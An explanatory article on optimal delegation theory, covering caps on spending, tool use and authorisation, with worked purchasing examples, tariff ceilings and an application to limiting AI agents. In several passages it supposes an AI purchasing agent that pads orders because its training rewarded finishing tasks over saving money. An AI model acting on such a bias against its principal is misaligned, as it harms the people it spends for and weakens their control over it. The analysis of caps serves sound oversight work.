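# Upper limits on an agent's authority: when caps on spending, tool use and authorisation are a good way to delegate

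## What it means to cap an agent's authority

A cap on authority is a rule that lets someone act freely up to a limit. A department head may sign purchase orders up to a certain amount. A member of the World Trade Organization may charge any import tariff up to a ceiling it has negotiated, and a user may let an AI assistant spend up to a fixed sum without asking. In each case, the party that sets the limit hands over the decision because it knows less about the matter than the party that acts under it. It sets a limit because the two do not want quite the same thing.

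Economists study such arrangements as the delegation problem. The principal sets the limits and bears the result, and the agent is the person or AI system that sees the facts and acts. In *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps* (Amador and Bagwell, 2013), the agent is well informed but biased, and the principal cannot make payments that depend on what the agent does. The principal therefore chooses a set of permissible actions and lets the agent pick from it. A wider set makes more use of the agent's knowledge but also lets the agent's bias influence the choice more.

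### A purchasing agent that overspends

For example, a firm might leave its supply orders to a purchasing agent, either a human buyer or an AI system. The right order size is between $0 and $10,000, depending on stock, prices and expected demand. The agent sees these facts and the firm does not. Economists call them the state, written θ. Here θ is the right order size as a fraction of $10,000, so θ = 0.35 when the right order is $3,500. The firm's prior, its probability distribution over states, is uniform, so it considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

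This agent always prefers to spend $2,000 more than the right amount. A human buyer might do so because people complain about empty shelves but not full ones. An AI system might do so because its training rewarded finishing tasks more than saving money. This gap is the bias, b, which is 0.2 here. The firm wants the action a = θ, and the agent wants a = θ + b.

The firm's loss is the squared distance between the action a and the right action θ, (a − θ)², averaged over all states. Squaring makes a $4,000 mistake four times as bad as a $2,000 mistake, and makes overspending as bad as underspending by the same amount. That symmetry is a poor assumption for some purchases (a missing part that stops a production line costs far more than a spare one), but squared loss keeps the arithmetic short and most of the literature uses it. The agent's loss is the squared distance from its favourite amount,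 θ + b, so if it cannot have that amount, it takes the nearest one allowed.

A permission set is the set of actions the agent may choose from. Under full discretion, it contains every action. The agent then overspends by $2,000 every time, and the loss is 0.2² = 0.04. If the firm instead allows only one fixed action, the agent's knowledge goes unused. The best fixed order is $5,000, with a loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. The typical miss (the square root of the loss) is then about $2,890, compared with $2,000 under full discretion. This firm gains more from the agent's knowledge than it loses from the agent's bias, so full discretion is better than a fixed order unless the agent overspends by more than about $2,890.

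A cap lies between these extremes. It is a permission set that allows every action up to an upper limit and none above it. Under a cap the agent takes its preferred amount for as long as that amount is within the limit, and otherwise it goes to the limit itself:

a = min(θ + b, cap).

With a cap of $7,000, a round figure that is not the best one for this firm, the agent behaves like this:

| Right order | Agent's preferred order | Order under the cap | Miss |
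|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 too much |
| $5,000 | $7,000 | $7,000 | $2,000 too much |
| $6,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 | $1,000 too much |
| $7,000 | $9,000 | $7,000 | none |
| $9,000 | $11,000 | $7,000 | $2,000 too little |
| $10,000 | $12,000 | $7,000 | $3,000 too little |

The cap doesn't change orders that should be under $5,000, which the agent still pads as before. It helps when the right size is between $5,000 and $9,000. Above $9,000 it does harm, because the shortfall is larger than the $2,000 excess the firm would otherwise have had. The lower half of the states adds 0.02 to the loss and the upper half adds (0.2³ + 0.3³)/3, or about 0.012. The total is roughly 0.032, a typical miss of $1,780. Even a cap chosen without much care does better here than full discretion.

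In practice, a request above the limit often goes to someone with more authority, which is called escalation. Malenko's *Optimal Design of Internal Capital Markets* describes this arrangement as widespread in firms. A division manager decides on investment projects below a certain size, and upper management decides on larger ones. The plain cap in the table does not allow escalation.

### Why the firm does not pay for restraint instead

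A permission set only allows or forbids actions, while a full contract can also attach a payment or reward to each one. For example, the firm could allow orders of any size but deduct more from the buyer's bonus for larger orders, by enough to offset the buyer's taste for overspending. The theory of delegation applies to principals who cannot use such payments, or who would harm themselves by trying.

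The law sometimes prevents a principal from paying an agent according to what the agent chooses. In an example from Amador and Bagwell, a regulator may decide which prices a monopoly can charge but may not pay the monopoly according to the price it picks. Legal rules also restrict such payments in politics, and elsewhere social or ethical considerations discourage them. World Trade Organization rules do not require governments to pay one another, and money rarely changes hands when members settle a dispute; members mostly negotiate tariff ceilings. Legislatures also set ceilings. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2021), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, point out that a bill authorising at most a given sum in effect lets the executive spend any amount from zero up to that sum.

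Inside firms, the obstacle is more often the side effects of performance pay. The economist Bengt Holmström devoted much of his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), to why firms tie pay to performance so sparingly. Pay that follows an easily measured result draws effort away from results that are hard to measure, and it invites manipulation. In his example, the bank Wells Fargo rewarded branch managers for selling extra products to existing customers, and as the targets tightened, some of them opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. A buyer whose bonus shrank with every dollar spent could similarly protect it by ordering shoddy goods. Holmström concludes that rules and restrictions often substitute for performance pay, and that the weaker the pay incentive, the more activities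 it makes sense to forbid. His lecture deals with effort rather than hidden facts, but the difficulty of pricing an agent's actions is the same.

The user of an AI agent may have no control over its rewards. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, contrast such a user with a developer, who can attach finely graded rewards to a model's actions during post-training, the later stage of training that reinforces desired behaviour. A user who decides how much of a computer an AI system may operate can only permit or refuse. In the paper's notation, a prohibited action carries a reward of minus infinity, so a permission set is a contract with no intermediate rewards.

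### Why a rule without payments comes down to a menu

The firm knows that its agent adds $2,000. Instead of setting a list of allowed amounts, it might seem better for the firm to ask the agent to state any need from $0 to $10,000, then approve $2,000 less than the stated amount.

The agent knows the procedure too, so when the right order is $5,000 and it would like $7,000, it states a need of $9,000 and gets $7,000. The deduction makes a difference only at the top of the range, where the agent can get no more than $8,000 whatever permitted need it states. The procedure therefore has the same effect as an $8,000 cap, but with more paperwork.

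The argument holds for any procedure of this kind. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, defines a mechanism in the standard way, as a set of messages that each participant may send and a function that turns the messages into an outcome. With a single agent, no payments and no element of chance, each message leads to one definite action, so the agent sends the message that leads to the action it likes best. The firm would get the same result in every state by listing the actions that the messages can produce and letting the agent choose among them. Kartik and colleagues treat this equivalence as standard, and Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, start from it. Without payments, the principal's contracting problem reduces to choosing which decisions to permit. Questionnaires and written justifications therefore don't let the firm avoid choosing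 a permission set if it cannot check what the agent writes in them.

That proviso matters because if the agent has to attach a stock count that it cannot fake, the firm can make approval depend on the count. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) surveys a family of models in which the principal verifies a proposal's worth before accepting it. The equivalence also requires the principal to keep its word. An agent that orders $5,000 under a $7,000 cap reveals that $3,000 was enough, and the firm will be tempted to trim the order. If it does, the agent will state a higher need next time.

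Lotteries are an exception, because a principal could answer some requests with a random draw between a small order and a large one, and no plain list of actions reproduces that. Kartik and colleagues find that lotteries are sometimes the best choice in their setting, but most of the literature excludes them. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) names only two works on optimal delegation that allow them.

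### Holmström's formulation

The problem in this form goes back to Holmström's 1977 Stanford thesis, *On Incentives and Control in Organizations*, and his 1984 chapter, *On the Theory of Delegation*. Before turning to economics, he had worked for Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate, gathering factory data for a planning model that would guide investment. He recalled in his Nobel lecture that people at the factories wanted to know which numbers to give him so that their own plans would get the money. In the formal version, the principal's and the agent's payoffs each depend on the action and the state, only the agent sees the state, and the principal chooses which actions to allow. According to Amador and Bagwell, Holmström gave conditions under which a best set of allowed actions exists and worked out the best sets in a series of examples, mostly assuming that the set is a single interval, with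 everything allowed between a lower and an upper limit. For one example with quadratic payoffs, he proved that an interval is best among all compact (closed and bounded) sets. A cap is an interval whose lower limit never matters, as when a purchasing agent always leans towards spending too much. Kartik and colleagues report that Holmström also showed that an agent whose preferences are closer to the principal's should get more discretion, provided that the sets of allowed actions are intervals. Later authors found the general conditions under which an interval, or a cap, is best.

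### The cap as a limit on an AI agent

Bergemann and colleagues, writing in September 2026, apply this model to AI systems almost unchanged. The state is uniform between 0 and 1, the losses are quadratic, and the highest permitted action "can represent a spending, tool-use, or authorization limit". They add a second ceiling, the most that the system is able to do, so the action is the smallest of the preferred action, the capability and the cap. Caps are not always the best permission sets in their setting, but they came close in simulations. A spending limit fits the model most directly. Limits on tools and authorisations fit if the permissions run from less to more, as with reading, editing and deleting a file, or with the value of the transactions that a system may approve. A single cap cannot govern access to both a calendar and a payroll, because the two do not lie on one scale.

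Bergemann and colleagues say an AI system's preferences can be read either as the rewards that training has instilled or as shorthand for behaviour coherent enough to look like the pursuit of a goal. The second reading is enough for the purchasing example. If a system's orders are consistently $2,000 too high, and it chooses the nearest permitted amount when a limit stops it, then a bias of b = 0.2 describes its behaviour, however it works internally.

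### Limiting bias and limiting the worst loss

Many spending limits guard against unintended orders, which the purchasing example has so far left out. Such orders result from a slipped decimal point, stolen credentials or a malfunction. A cap of this sort limits the worst possible loss, and it works quite differently from a cap meant to counter bias.

Suppose the firm sets its limit at $12,000. The largest right order is $10,000 and the agent adds $2,000, so the limit never binds in ordinary business and the loss from bias stays at 0.04. Now suppose a fault turns one order in a thousand from $5,000 into $50,000. Without a limit, the squared miss is 4.5², or about 20, which adds 0.02 to the average loss, half the loss from bias. With the $12,000 limit, the same fault adds about 0.0005. This protection would be useful even if the agent had no bias and so needed no cap to correct it.

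A firm setting a cap against bias needs an estimate of b and a prior over the orders it expects, while a firm bounding its worst loss needs to know how much it can afford to lose on one order and how often things go badly wrong. The two purposes overlap when the firm is unsure how biased its agent is. In the model of Bergemann and colleagues, a single cap limits the losses from a badly biased system and leaves a well-behaved system most of its discretion.

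An outsider cannot always tell from the record which purpose a limit serves. Members of the World Trade Organization often charge tariffs well below their ceilings, and Amador and Bagwell show that a well-designed cap against bias can produce this pattern, because only governments under strong pressure from domestic industry raise tariffs to the ceiling. The $7,000 cap likewise leaves half of all orders unaffected. But a limit that no ordinary order reaches does not curb bias. If a firm copies its $12,000 fraud limit into its purchasing policy, it is protected against a misplaced decimal point, but its agent will still add $2,000 to every order.

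## Checking that a cap is the right shape of rule

The $7,000 cap on the purchasing agent gave a smaller loss than full discretion or a fixed order, but the firm could choose many other permission sets. It could allow any order up to $5,000 and also orders of exactly $8,000, or it could allow only four round sums. Such sets have gaps, meaning forbidden amounts with permitted amounts on both sides. If an agent pads its orders, a gap can lower some of them and raise others. Under the first set, an agent that wants $6,000 may settle for $5,000, but one that wants $7,000 will go up to $8,000. The case for a cap depends on how these two effects balance.

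### Why a gap does not help when all states are equally likely

Suppose the firm has no cap but forbids orders between $4,000 and $6,000. When the right order is $2,500, the agent would like to order $4,500 but drops to $4,000, so it overspends by $1,500 instead of $2,000. When the right order is $3,500, it would like to order $5,500 but goes up to $6,000, so it overspends by $2,500 instead of $2,000. With overspending measured in thousands of dollars, the squares add up to 2.25 + 6.25 = 8.5, compared with 4 + 4 = 8 without the ban.

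The same thing happens with any gap. An agent that moves down by a distance d misses by b − d, and one that moves up by d misses by b + d. Under a uniform prior the two are equally likely, and

(b − d)² + (b + d)² = 2b² + 2d².

The helpful and harmful effects of the bias cancel out, leaving 2d² of extra loss. Over all the orders it displaces, a gap of width w adds w³/12 to the loss. A gap of any width therefore increases the loss, though a $2,000 gap adds only about 0.0007, compared with the 0.04 that the firm loses under full discretion.

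This is most of a proof that a cap is best. Take any permission set whose highest action is one that the agent might want. Filling its gaps lowers the loss. Removing any lower limit does too, because a lower limit only pushes orders up. What remains is a cap. The top of the range is different because there the firm can forbid amounts without leaving a permitted one on the far side, so every order it displaces moves down. (An isolated action above anything the agent could want takes a separate argument, with the same result.)

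### An agent that barely responds to the facts

The calculation assumed that the agent's preferred order rises dollar for dollar with the right one. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in settings with no transfers*, kept the uniform prior and the quadratic loss but let the bias vary linearly with the state θ, so that the agent wants sθ + k, where s and k are constants. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, summarise the result as showing that an interval is best as long as the bias is not very sensitive to the state, but that the best set contains just two actions if the bias is sensitive enough.

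Repeating the gap calculation shows that a small gap now changes the loss in proportion to 2 − 1/s, which raises the loss if s is above 1/2 and lowers it if s is below 1/2. So for a cap to be the right shape of rule, the agent's preferred action has to move at least half as far as the principal's when the facts change.

A timid buyer who dislikes unusual orders would fail this test. Suppose the buyer starts from $5,000 and goes only a quarter of the way towards the right amount, ordering $4,000 when $1,000 is right and $6,000 when $9,000 is right. Under full discretion the loss is about 0.047. A cap increases the loss, because this buyer's large orders are already too small. If the firm instead permits only orders of $2,500 or $7,500, the buyer picks the lower sum when the right order is below $5,000 and the higher one otherwise. The loss falls to about 0.021, because the buyer knows the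 right amount but underreacts to it, and the gap between the permitted sums forces a larger response.

The timid buyer also errs in both directions, whereas a cap suits an agent that errs upwards, though not necessarily in every state. Under Ball and Gao's conditions, the bias must not be negative in the lowest state, and it must be positive in the highest state and on average. The best interval then has a binding upper limit and no binding lower limit. If an agent skimped on the smallest orders, the firm might also need a floor.

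### How fast the prior may fall

The two sides of a gap balance only if the states just below its middle are as common as those just above. If small orders are much more common than large ones, more of the displaced orders move down than up, and the gap can pay. For a constant bias b and a prior with density f, a narrow gap of width w changes the loss by approximately

(w³/12) × (f + b f′),

where f′ is the slope of the density. The gap therefore does harm as long as f′/f > −1/b, which is the condition Ball and Gao give for a constant bias. In words, the density must not fall too fast in proportion to its height, and a smaller bias makes the test easier to pass. A density that falls at exactly the limiting rate halves over a distance of about 0.69b. With a $2,000 bias, the firm should therefore worry if orders of one size are twice as common as orders $1,390 larger, while with a $200 bias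 the same drop would have to happen within about $140.

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, found a condition of this kind for people who save too little, and applied it to governments that spend too much. In the second case, citizens get welfare θU(g) + W(c) from public services g and private consumption c, and only the government sees how valuable the services are, which is θ. The government maximises θU(g)/β + W(c) instead, with β below 1, so it overweights public services. A spending cap is the best rule if and only if

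F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ)

never decreases as θ rises, up to the state at which the cap begins to bind. F(θ) is the probability that the state is θ or lower. For a smooth density, the condition is the same as

θf′/f ≥ −(2 − β)/(1 − β).

If the government values services 25% more than its citizens do (β = 0.8), the right-hand side is −6, so the density may fall by up to about 6% when the need for services rises by 1%. If the government values services twice as much as its citizens do, the limit is 3%. Any density that never falls passes the test, and so do some common densities that do fall, such as the exponential and the log-normal, for at least some parameter values. This test adapts the constant-bias test to a bias that grows in proportion to the need.

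Where the condition fails, *Commitment vs. Flexibility* shows that the designer can improve on any cap by also forbidding some choices in the ranges where the density drops too fast. But the best rule still has an upper limit. In the purchasing example, once the right order exceeds $8,000, the agent wants more than $10,000, which no state of demand could justify. The firm loses nothing by treating all such requests alike, and it does better with a limit somewhat below $10,000. *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, by Ambrus and Egorov, later corrected part of this analysis, showing that the best rule may attach wasteful costs to some choices, even at the top, which a plain permission set does not do.

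Alonso and Matouschek kept quadratic payoffs but allowed any prior and let the bias vary with the state in any way. They found a necessary and sufficient condition for an interval to be optimal, and showed that it holds when the two parties' preferences are close enough. The formula with −1/b makes this plausible, because the limit on the density's fall disappears as b approaches zero. Kartik and colleagues point out that if the condition fails, Holmström's principle of giving a better-aligned agent more discretion may fail too.

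Lotteries do not change the answer much. Kováč and Mylovanov (2009) allowed them, and according to Ball and Gao, an ordinary interval is still best with quadratic payoffs, under a condition slightly weaker than their own: the density has to pass the test only in states where the agent gets its preferred action. What the prior does above the point where the cap starts to bind does not matter. (A lottery over caps can help a principal who does not know the prior.)

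That relaxation is useful in practice because it lets a single bell-shaped prior pass. As orders get larger, such a density falls ever faster relative to its height, so it may well break the −1/b limit, but only above the cap. At the best cap, the states in which the cap binds lie on average exactly b above the state where it starts to bind. If the density were already falling faster than the limit there, it would fall faster still beyond that point, and the average would be less than b. The same argument covers every log-concave density, including the uniform, the normal and the exponential. So a firm with one typical order size and some spread around it can use a cap without much worry, provided its agent's bias is roughly constant.

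### Tariff ceilings

All these results except those on savings and public spending assume squared losses. Amador and Bagwell dropped that assumption and used tariff ceilings as their main application. In their model, two countries negotiate before either knows how hard its own industries will press for protection. The importing government, which is the agent, later sees this pressure (the state in the model) and sets the tariff. The principal's objective is the two governments' joint welfare.

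The importing government sets its tariff too high because it ignores the harm the tariff does abroad. In the paper's competitive model, the tariff improves the importer's terms of trade at the exporter's expense. In a second model, where firms sell differentiated products, it shifts spending from foreign products to domestic ones. In both models, the gap between joint welfare and the importing government's welfare depends on the tariff but not on the political pressure.

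For cases like this, a cap is best across a broad range of settings if the density of the state never falls and the agent's welfare is never more than twice as concave as the principal's. Concavity measures how quickly a party's welfare drops as the action moves away from the one it prefers. An agent with very concave welfare changes its action little when the state changes, so the limit of two is another form of the timid-buyer test. With quadratic payoffs, an agent whose welfare is twice as concave as the principal's changes its action exactly half as much as the principal would. Amador and Bagwell also give a condition for the linear-demand version of their model that permits some falling densities.

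A simple ceiling is still the best rule when governments can compensate each other, as long as enough of the compensation is wasted. If payments are efficient enough, governments can do better. The tariff ceiling shows how much a designer has to check. A trade negotiator would need to know that governments lean towards protection, which is obvious from the outside. The negotiator would also need to know that governments respond strongly enough to pressure and that extreme pressure isn't much rarer than moderate pressure below the ceiling, neither of which is obvious.

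### Orders that come in two sizes

A prior with two separate peaks is more dangerous than one with a single peak. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example with two states. Suppose a firm is equally likely to need one machine for $5,000 or two for a total of $10,000, and its agent likes to add $1,000 of extras. In symbols, θ is 0.5 or 1, and b = 0.1. (Jia measures actions on the agent's scale, so the original figures are 0.1 lower.)

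The firm can permit orders of exactly $5,000 and exactly $10,000. An agent that wants $6,000 takes $5,000, because that is nearer than $10,000, and an agent that wants $11,000 takes $10,000. The firm gets what it wants in both states, so its loss is zero. No cap can do this, because a cap low enough to stop the $1,000 of extras on a single machine also prevents the firm from buying two. The best cap is $10,000, which removes the extras from the large order but leaves them on the small one. The loss is then half of 0.1², or 0.005.

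Jia shows that the trouble doesn't come from the artificial assumption of two exact sums. Jia spreads each sum into a narrow hump and gives every other order size some small probability, so that the prior has a positive density everywhere. The loss under a given cap changes only slightly when the prior changes slightly. As the humps get narrower, the lowest loss that any cap can achieve therefore approaches 0.005 again, while the loss from permitting only the two sums approaches zero, so once the humps are narrow enough, permitting only the two sums is better than any cap.

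Smoothing removes the jumps from the prior but leaves a steep drop on the upper side of the lower hump, well below the cap. For a bell-shaped hump with standard deviation σ, the density falls faster than the earlier test's limit of −1/b at points more than σ²/b above the peak. With b = 0.1 and a standard deviation of $500, that distance is only $250. A cap would be the best rule only if the humps were wide enough to merge.

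Other work confirms that a cap may not be the best rule when there are only a few possible states. Amador and Bagwell cite a 2009 paper by Bagwell in which political pressure takes only two values and the best trade agreement is not a tariff cap. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, worked out the best sets of permitted actions for any finite number of states. These sets differ in structure from Holmström's but converge to his as the number of states grows.

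However, the two-sum rule depends much more on the prior than the cap does. If the firm is wrong and every order size from zero to $10,000 is equally likely, permitting only $5,000 and $10,000 gives a loss of about 0.057, compared with about 0.009 under the $10,000 cap. Dropping the cap in that case adds about 0.048 to the loss, nearly ten times the 0.005 the firm gives up by keeping the cap when orders do come in two sizes. A firm should have good records of past orders before it replaces a cap with a short list.

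### Finding the best set when a cap fails

Some real permission sets are short lists. Hospitals ask volunteers to choose from fixed shifts, and charities suggest a few donation amounts. *Generalized Delegation* (Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo, 2025) mentions these examples and gives sufficient conditions for rules with gaps to be best. It considers "escalators-and-stairs" rules. On an escalator, the agent takes its preferred action, which rises smoothly with the state; on a stair, it takes the same action over a range of states. A cap is an escalator that ends in one stair, and the two-machine rule is two stairs.

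Two requirements keep such a rule consistent with the agent's own choices. The agent must be indifferent between two neighbouring stairs in the state where it switches from one to the other. With squared losses, it switches when its preferred action is halfway between them, so the buyer of machines switches when it would like $7,500. Where an escalator meets a stair, the action must not jump. A designer can propose a rule that meets these requirements and then check the payoffs and the prior against the theorem, which covers intervals, finite lists and mixtures of the two. The theorem's conditions are sufficient, so a rule that fails them may still be the best.

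*Persuasion Meets Delegation* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2025) compares two ways of influencing an agent: restricting what it may do and restricting what it learns. The paper shows that under standard assumptions about the agent's preferences, the two problems are equivalent, so a solution to one is a solution to the other. A permission set without lotteries corresponds to a disclosure rule that divides the states into ranges, some of which may contain only a single state, and lets the agent learn only which range the state is in. Theorists can therefore use what they know about information disclosure to study permission sets, including sets with gaps, though the result gives designers nothing new to check.

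### An agent that has to find out the facts

In all the models so far, the agent knows the state from the start. A purchasing agent, human or AI, may instead have to check the stock and call suppliers, and it might skip this if it can place a plausible order anyway. Szalay (2005) studied an unbiased agent who can learn the state through effort. Under certain conditions, the best permission set has a gap around the action that both parties would favour if they knew nothing. The gap makes ignorance worse for the agent, because an agent that has not learned the state can no longer choose that safe middle action.

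Ball and Gao add an upward bias. In their model, the agent chooses how much effort to make, and the effort determines the probability that it learns the state exactly. If it fails, it learns nothing. They find that the best set takes one of three forms:

- A hollow set has a cap and a gap around the agent's favourite uninformed action.
- An interval has a cap low enough to exclude that action altogether.
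- A high-point set is an interval plus one isolated action that both parties consider too high in every state.

With a uniform prior and squared losses, a hollow set is best whenever b is at most 1/4, whatever the cost of learning. The agent in the first example, which pads its orders by $2,000, is in this range. If it hasn't checked the stock, it expects the right order to be $5,000 and would like to spend $7,000. The firm might forbid orders between $6,500 and $7,500. An uninformed agent is then indifferent between those two amounts, and the model assumes that it picks $6,500, which is closer to what the firm wants. The firm also sets the cap higher than it would for an agent that already knew the state, because permission to place larger orders gives the agent more reason to learn it. The best width for the gap depends on the cost of learning.

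When b is above about 0.36, a hollow set is never best, because letting the agent choose actions above the one it prefers when uninformed harms the firm too much. When b is between 1/4 and 0.36, whether a hollow set is best depends on the cost of learning. High-point sets can be best when learning is very costly. The agent picks the isolated action only if it finds that the state is very high, and that possibility gives it a reason to learn the state.

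The gap works for the same reason as in the two-machine example. Agents that fail to learn the state all have the same belief and want the same action, so the distribution of agents' beliefs has a lump at that belief and falls steeply beyond it. This depends on learning being all or nothing, and Ball and Gao leave more flexible learning to future work. They also find that the firm can do better with a slightly biased agent than with an unbiased one, because it can then exclude the action the agent would prefer when uninformed without excluding the one the firm would prefer. In their numerical example, the most useful bias is at most about 0.045, or $450 an order.

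### An agent whose effort changes what is needed

Effort can also change the state itself. Gerardi, Maestri and Monzon (2024, *Delegation with Endogenous States*) consider an agent that agrees with the principal about the right action in every state but would rather not work. The state is uniformly distributed over a range, and the agent's effort moves the ends of that range. Since the agent has no bias to correct, any limit in the best rule is there only to make the agent work.

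In one example, a manager opens a new branch, and the harder the manager works, the more customers it is likely to attract. The manager then decides how many people to employ. The best permission set is a floor, which requires the manager to hire at least a certain number. A lazy manager then risks running a large branch with few customers, which both parties want to avoid. The floor can be severe. In a numerical case from the paper, with effort set at 0.5, the right action lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and the best permission set forbids everything below 1.

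If effort lowers the amount needed, the best set is a ceiling. For example, careful maintenance might reduce repair bills, so a limit on the repair budget would encourage it even if the manager had no wish to overspend. If effort brings the state closer to an ideal, as when careful interviewing produces a balanced team, the best set has both a floor and a ceiling. If effort makes extreme outcomes more likely, the best set has a gap in the middle. Gerardi and colleagues give the example of an official who can either adapt an existing project or try to develop a better one from scratch, which might turn out very well or very badly. The mayor should allow the official a large budget or none, so that a mediocre project never gets the moderate funding that would suit it.

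A firm therefore needs to know whether its agent's effort raises or lowers the state before it relies on a cap to encourage work. A cap on hiring would discourage the branch manager from working hard, because it would bind only when hard work had brought in more customers than the permitted staff could serve.

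## Setting the level of the cap

Once a firm has decided to use a cap, it only has to choose the level. If the cap is too high, the agent can keep padding orders that a lower cap could have trimmed, and if it is too low, the firm runs short whenever it needs a lot.

### The average among orders that reach the cap

A small change in the cap affects only the orders that the cap limits. Suppose the firm raises its $7,000 cap by $100. An agent that wanted to order $6,000 still does. But when the right order is above $5,000, the agent now orders $7,100 instead of $7,000. That is an improvement if the right order is above $7,000 and a mistake if it is between $5,000 and $7,000.

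With squared losses, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to the size of the miss, so the firm can set the cap by averaging the misses. Suppose all right orders from zero to $10,000 are equally likely. A $7,000 cap binds when the right order is above $5,000. Those orders average $7,500, so the cap is $500 too low. A $9,000 cap binds when the right order is above $7,000. Those orders average $8,500, so the cap is $500 too high. An $8,000 cap binds when the right order is above $6,000. Those orders average $8,000, so the firm should set the cap at that level.

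The best cap therefore equals the average action that the principal wants among the cases where the cap binds. In symbols,

c = E[θ | θ > c − b],

because the agent reaches the cap c once θ + b exceeds it. The cap appears on both sides of the equation, since moving it changes which orders it holds down, but the firm can find it by repetition. Starting from $7,000, it moves to $7,500, then to the average of right orders above $5,500, which is $7,750, then to $7,875. Each step halves the remaining distance to $8,000.

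In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2004) derive this condition for a constant bias and a general prior, treating the action as the size of an investment. They study a principal that might go back on its word, and the condition helps with that problem. When the agent asks for more than $8,000, the firm learns only that the right order is above $6,000. With only that information, it would choose $8,000 itself, so it has no reason to overrule its cap and is tempted to reduce only orders below it.

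The condition also means that the best cap leaves the firm spending too much on small projects and too little on large ones. A cap that cuts some fully justified large orders isn't necessarily too low, because at the best level these shortfalls exactly offset the overspending on the other orders at the cap.

McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026), in *Prior-Free Delegation*, write the same condition differently, so that the agent's preferred action in some state equals the principal's average preferred action above that state. They construct a prior that meets this condition across a whole range of states. With a constant bias, its density falls at exactly the limiting rate of −1/b from the test for gaps, and there is a lump of probability at the highest state. Every cap from b to 1 then gives the same loss. They use this prior as the worst case for a principal that does not know the mix of cases.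 The example also shows that the level of a cap matters only if orders above the binding point exceed that point by an average that differs from the bias.

### What the best cap is worth

Under the uniform prior, the average of the states above any point is halfway between that point and 1. The condition becomes c = (1 + c − b)/2, which gives

c = 1 − b.

The best cap is the largest amount the firm could ever want minus the agent's usual excess, b. This rule works until b reaches 1/2, when the cap binds in every state. An agent with a larger bias wants more than $5,000 even when the right order is zero, so a $5,000 cap amounts to a fixed order of $5,000. Lowering the cap further would move every order away from the average need, so the best cap stays at 1/2, or $5,000.

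To find the loss under any cap, add up two parts. In states below c − b, the agent overspends by b, which contributes b²(c − b). In the remaining states, the action is c and the misses run from b too much to 1 − c too little, which contributes b³/3 + (1 − c)³/3. For caps between b and 1 + b, the total is

loss = c·b² + (1 − c)³/3 − 2b³/3.

Its slope is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at c = 1 − b. Bergemann and colleagues obtain the same expression, with the sign reversed because they write it as a payoff. At the best cap, the loss is

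b² − (4/3)b³,

compared with b² under full discretion and 1/12 under the best fixed action.

For the agent that overspends by $2,000, the best cap is $8,000. This cap lowers the loss from 0.04 to about 0.0293, and the typical miss from $2,000 to about $1,713. If the agent overspends by $4,000, the best cap is $6,000, which lowers the typical miss from $4,000 to about $2,733. The table shows other cases. The typical miss under a fixed $5,000 order is $2,887 in every case.

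| Overspend, and typical miss without a cap | Best cap | Share of orders at the cap | Typical miss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $9,800 | 4% | $197 |
| $1,000 | $9,000 | 20% | $931 |
| $2,000 | $8,000 | 40% | $1,713 |
| $2,887 | $7,113 | 58% | $2,264 |
| $4,000 | $6,000 | 80% | $2,733 |
| $5,000 | $5,000 | 100% | $2,887 |

A more biased agent gets a tighter cap. Each extra $1,000 of overspending lowers the cap by $1,000 and the point at which it starts to bind by $2,000, so the agent's discretion shrinks twice as fast as the cap. The direction is the same for other priors. Alonso and Matouschek show that when a cap is the best kind of rule, a smaller bias raises the point at which the best cap starts to bind. The cap rises too, because it equals the average need above that point.

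The table also shows that a cap is most useful when the agent's overspending is moderate. If the agent overspends by $200, the cap does little because it affects only one order in 25. If the agent overspends by $4,000, the cap is much better than full discretion, but its typical miss is only $154 smaller than with a fixed order. At an overspend of $2,887, where full discretion and a fixed order are equally bad, the best cap reduces the loss by 38%.

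### What a wrong level costs

The loss formula also shows how much a badly set cap adds to the smallest possible loss. A cap that is too high by e adds e²(b − e/3), and a cap that is too low by e adds e²(b + e/3). The first expression holds until the cap reaches 1 + b, where the cap stops having any effect, and the second until the cap falls to b, where it binds in every state. The table below gives the results for the agent that overspends by $2,000. Its last column shows the reduction in loss compared with full discretion, as a share of the largest reduction that a cap can achieve.

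| Cap | Typical miss | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $2,373 | worse than no cap |
| $6,000 | $2,000 | none |
| $7,000 | $1,780 | 78% |
| $8,000 | $1,713 | 100% |
| $9,000 | $1,761 | 84% |
| $10,000 | $1,862 | 50% |
| $11,000 | $1,958 | 16% |
| $12,000 | $2,000 | none |

Setting the cap $1,000 too high or too low costs less than a quarter of the gain. Larger errors are much worse when the cap is too low. A cap that is $2,000 too low loses the whole gain, while one that is $2,000 too high keeps half of it. This is because the agent never overspends by more than $2,000, however loose the cap is, but a tight cap can leave the firm short without any such limit.

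The same fractions apply to other biases. A cap at 1, the largest amount the principal would ever want, gives half the possible gain for any bias up to 1/2, and more than half for larger ones. A cap at 1 − 2b gives no gain when b is below 1/3 and does worse than no cap when b is above 1/3.

A firm could easily arrive at 1 − 2b by mistake. Suppose it looks at the orders the agent placed before there was a cap. The largest is $12,000, which already includes $2,000 of padding, so the firm has to subtract the padding twice to get the best cap, $8,000. Jia gives 1 − 2b as the best cap under a uniform prior for the same reason, because the state variable there is the amount the agent wants. But if the firm starts from its largest true need, $10,000, and subtracts the padding twice, it gets a cap of $6,000, which is no better than having no cap.

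A designer who is unsure of the right level should therefore choose the higher of two plausible numbers. The largest justifiable order is a reasonable starting point, because it requires no estimate of the bias, and the firm can lower the cap as its records show how much the agent pads. (Doubt about the bias itself is different: it calls for a slightly tighter cap than the average bias would suggest, because overspending does disproportionate harm when the bias is large.)

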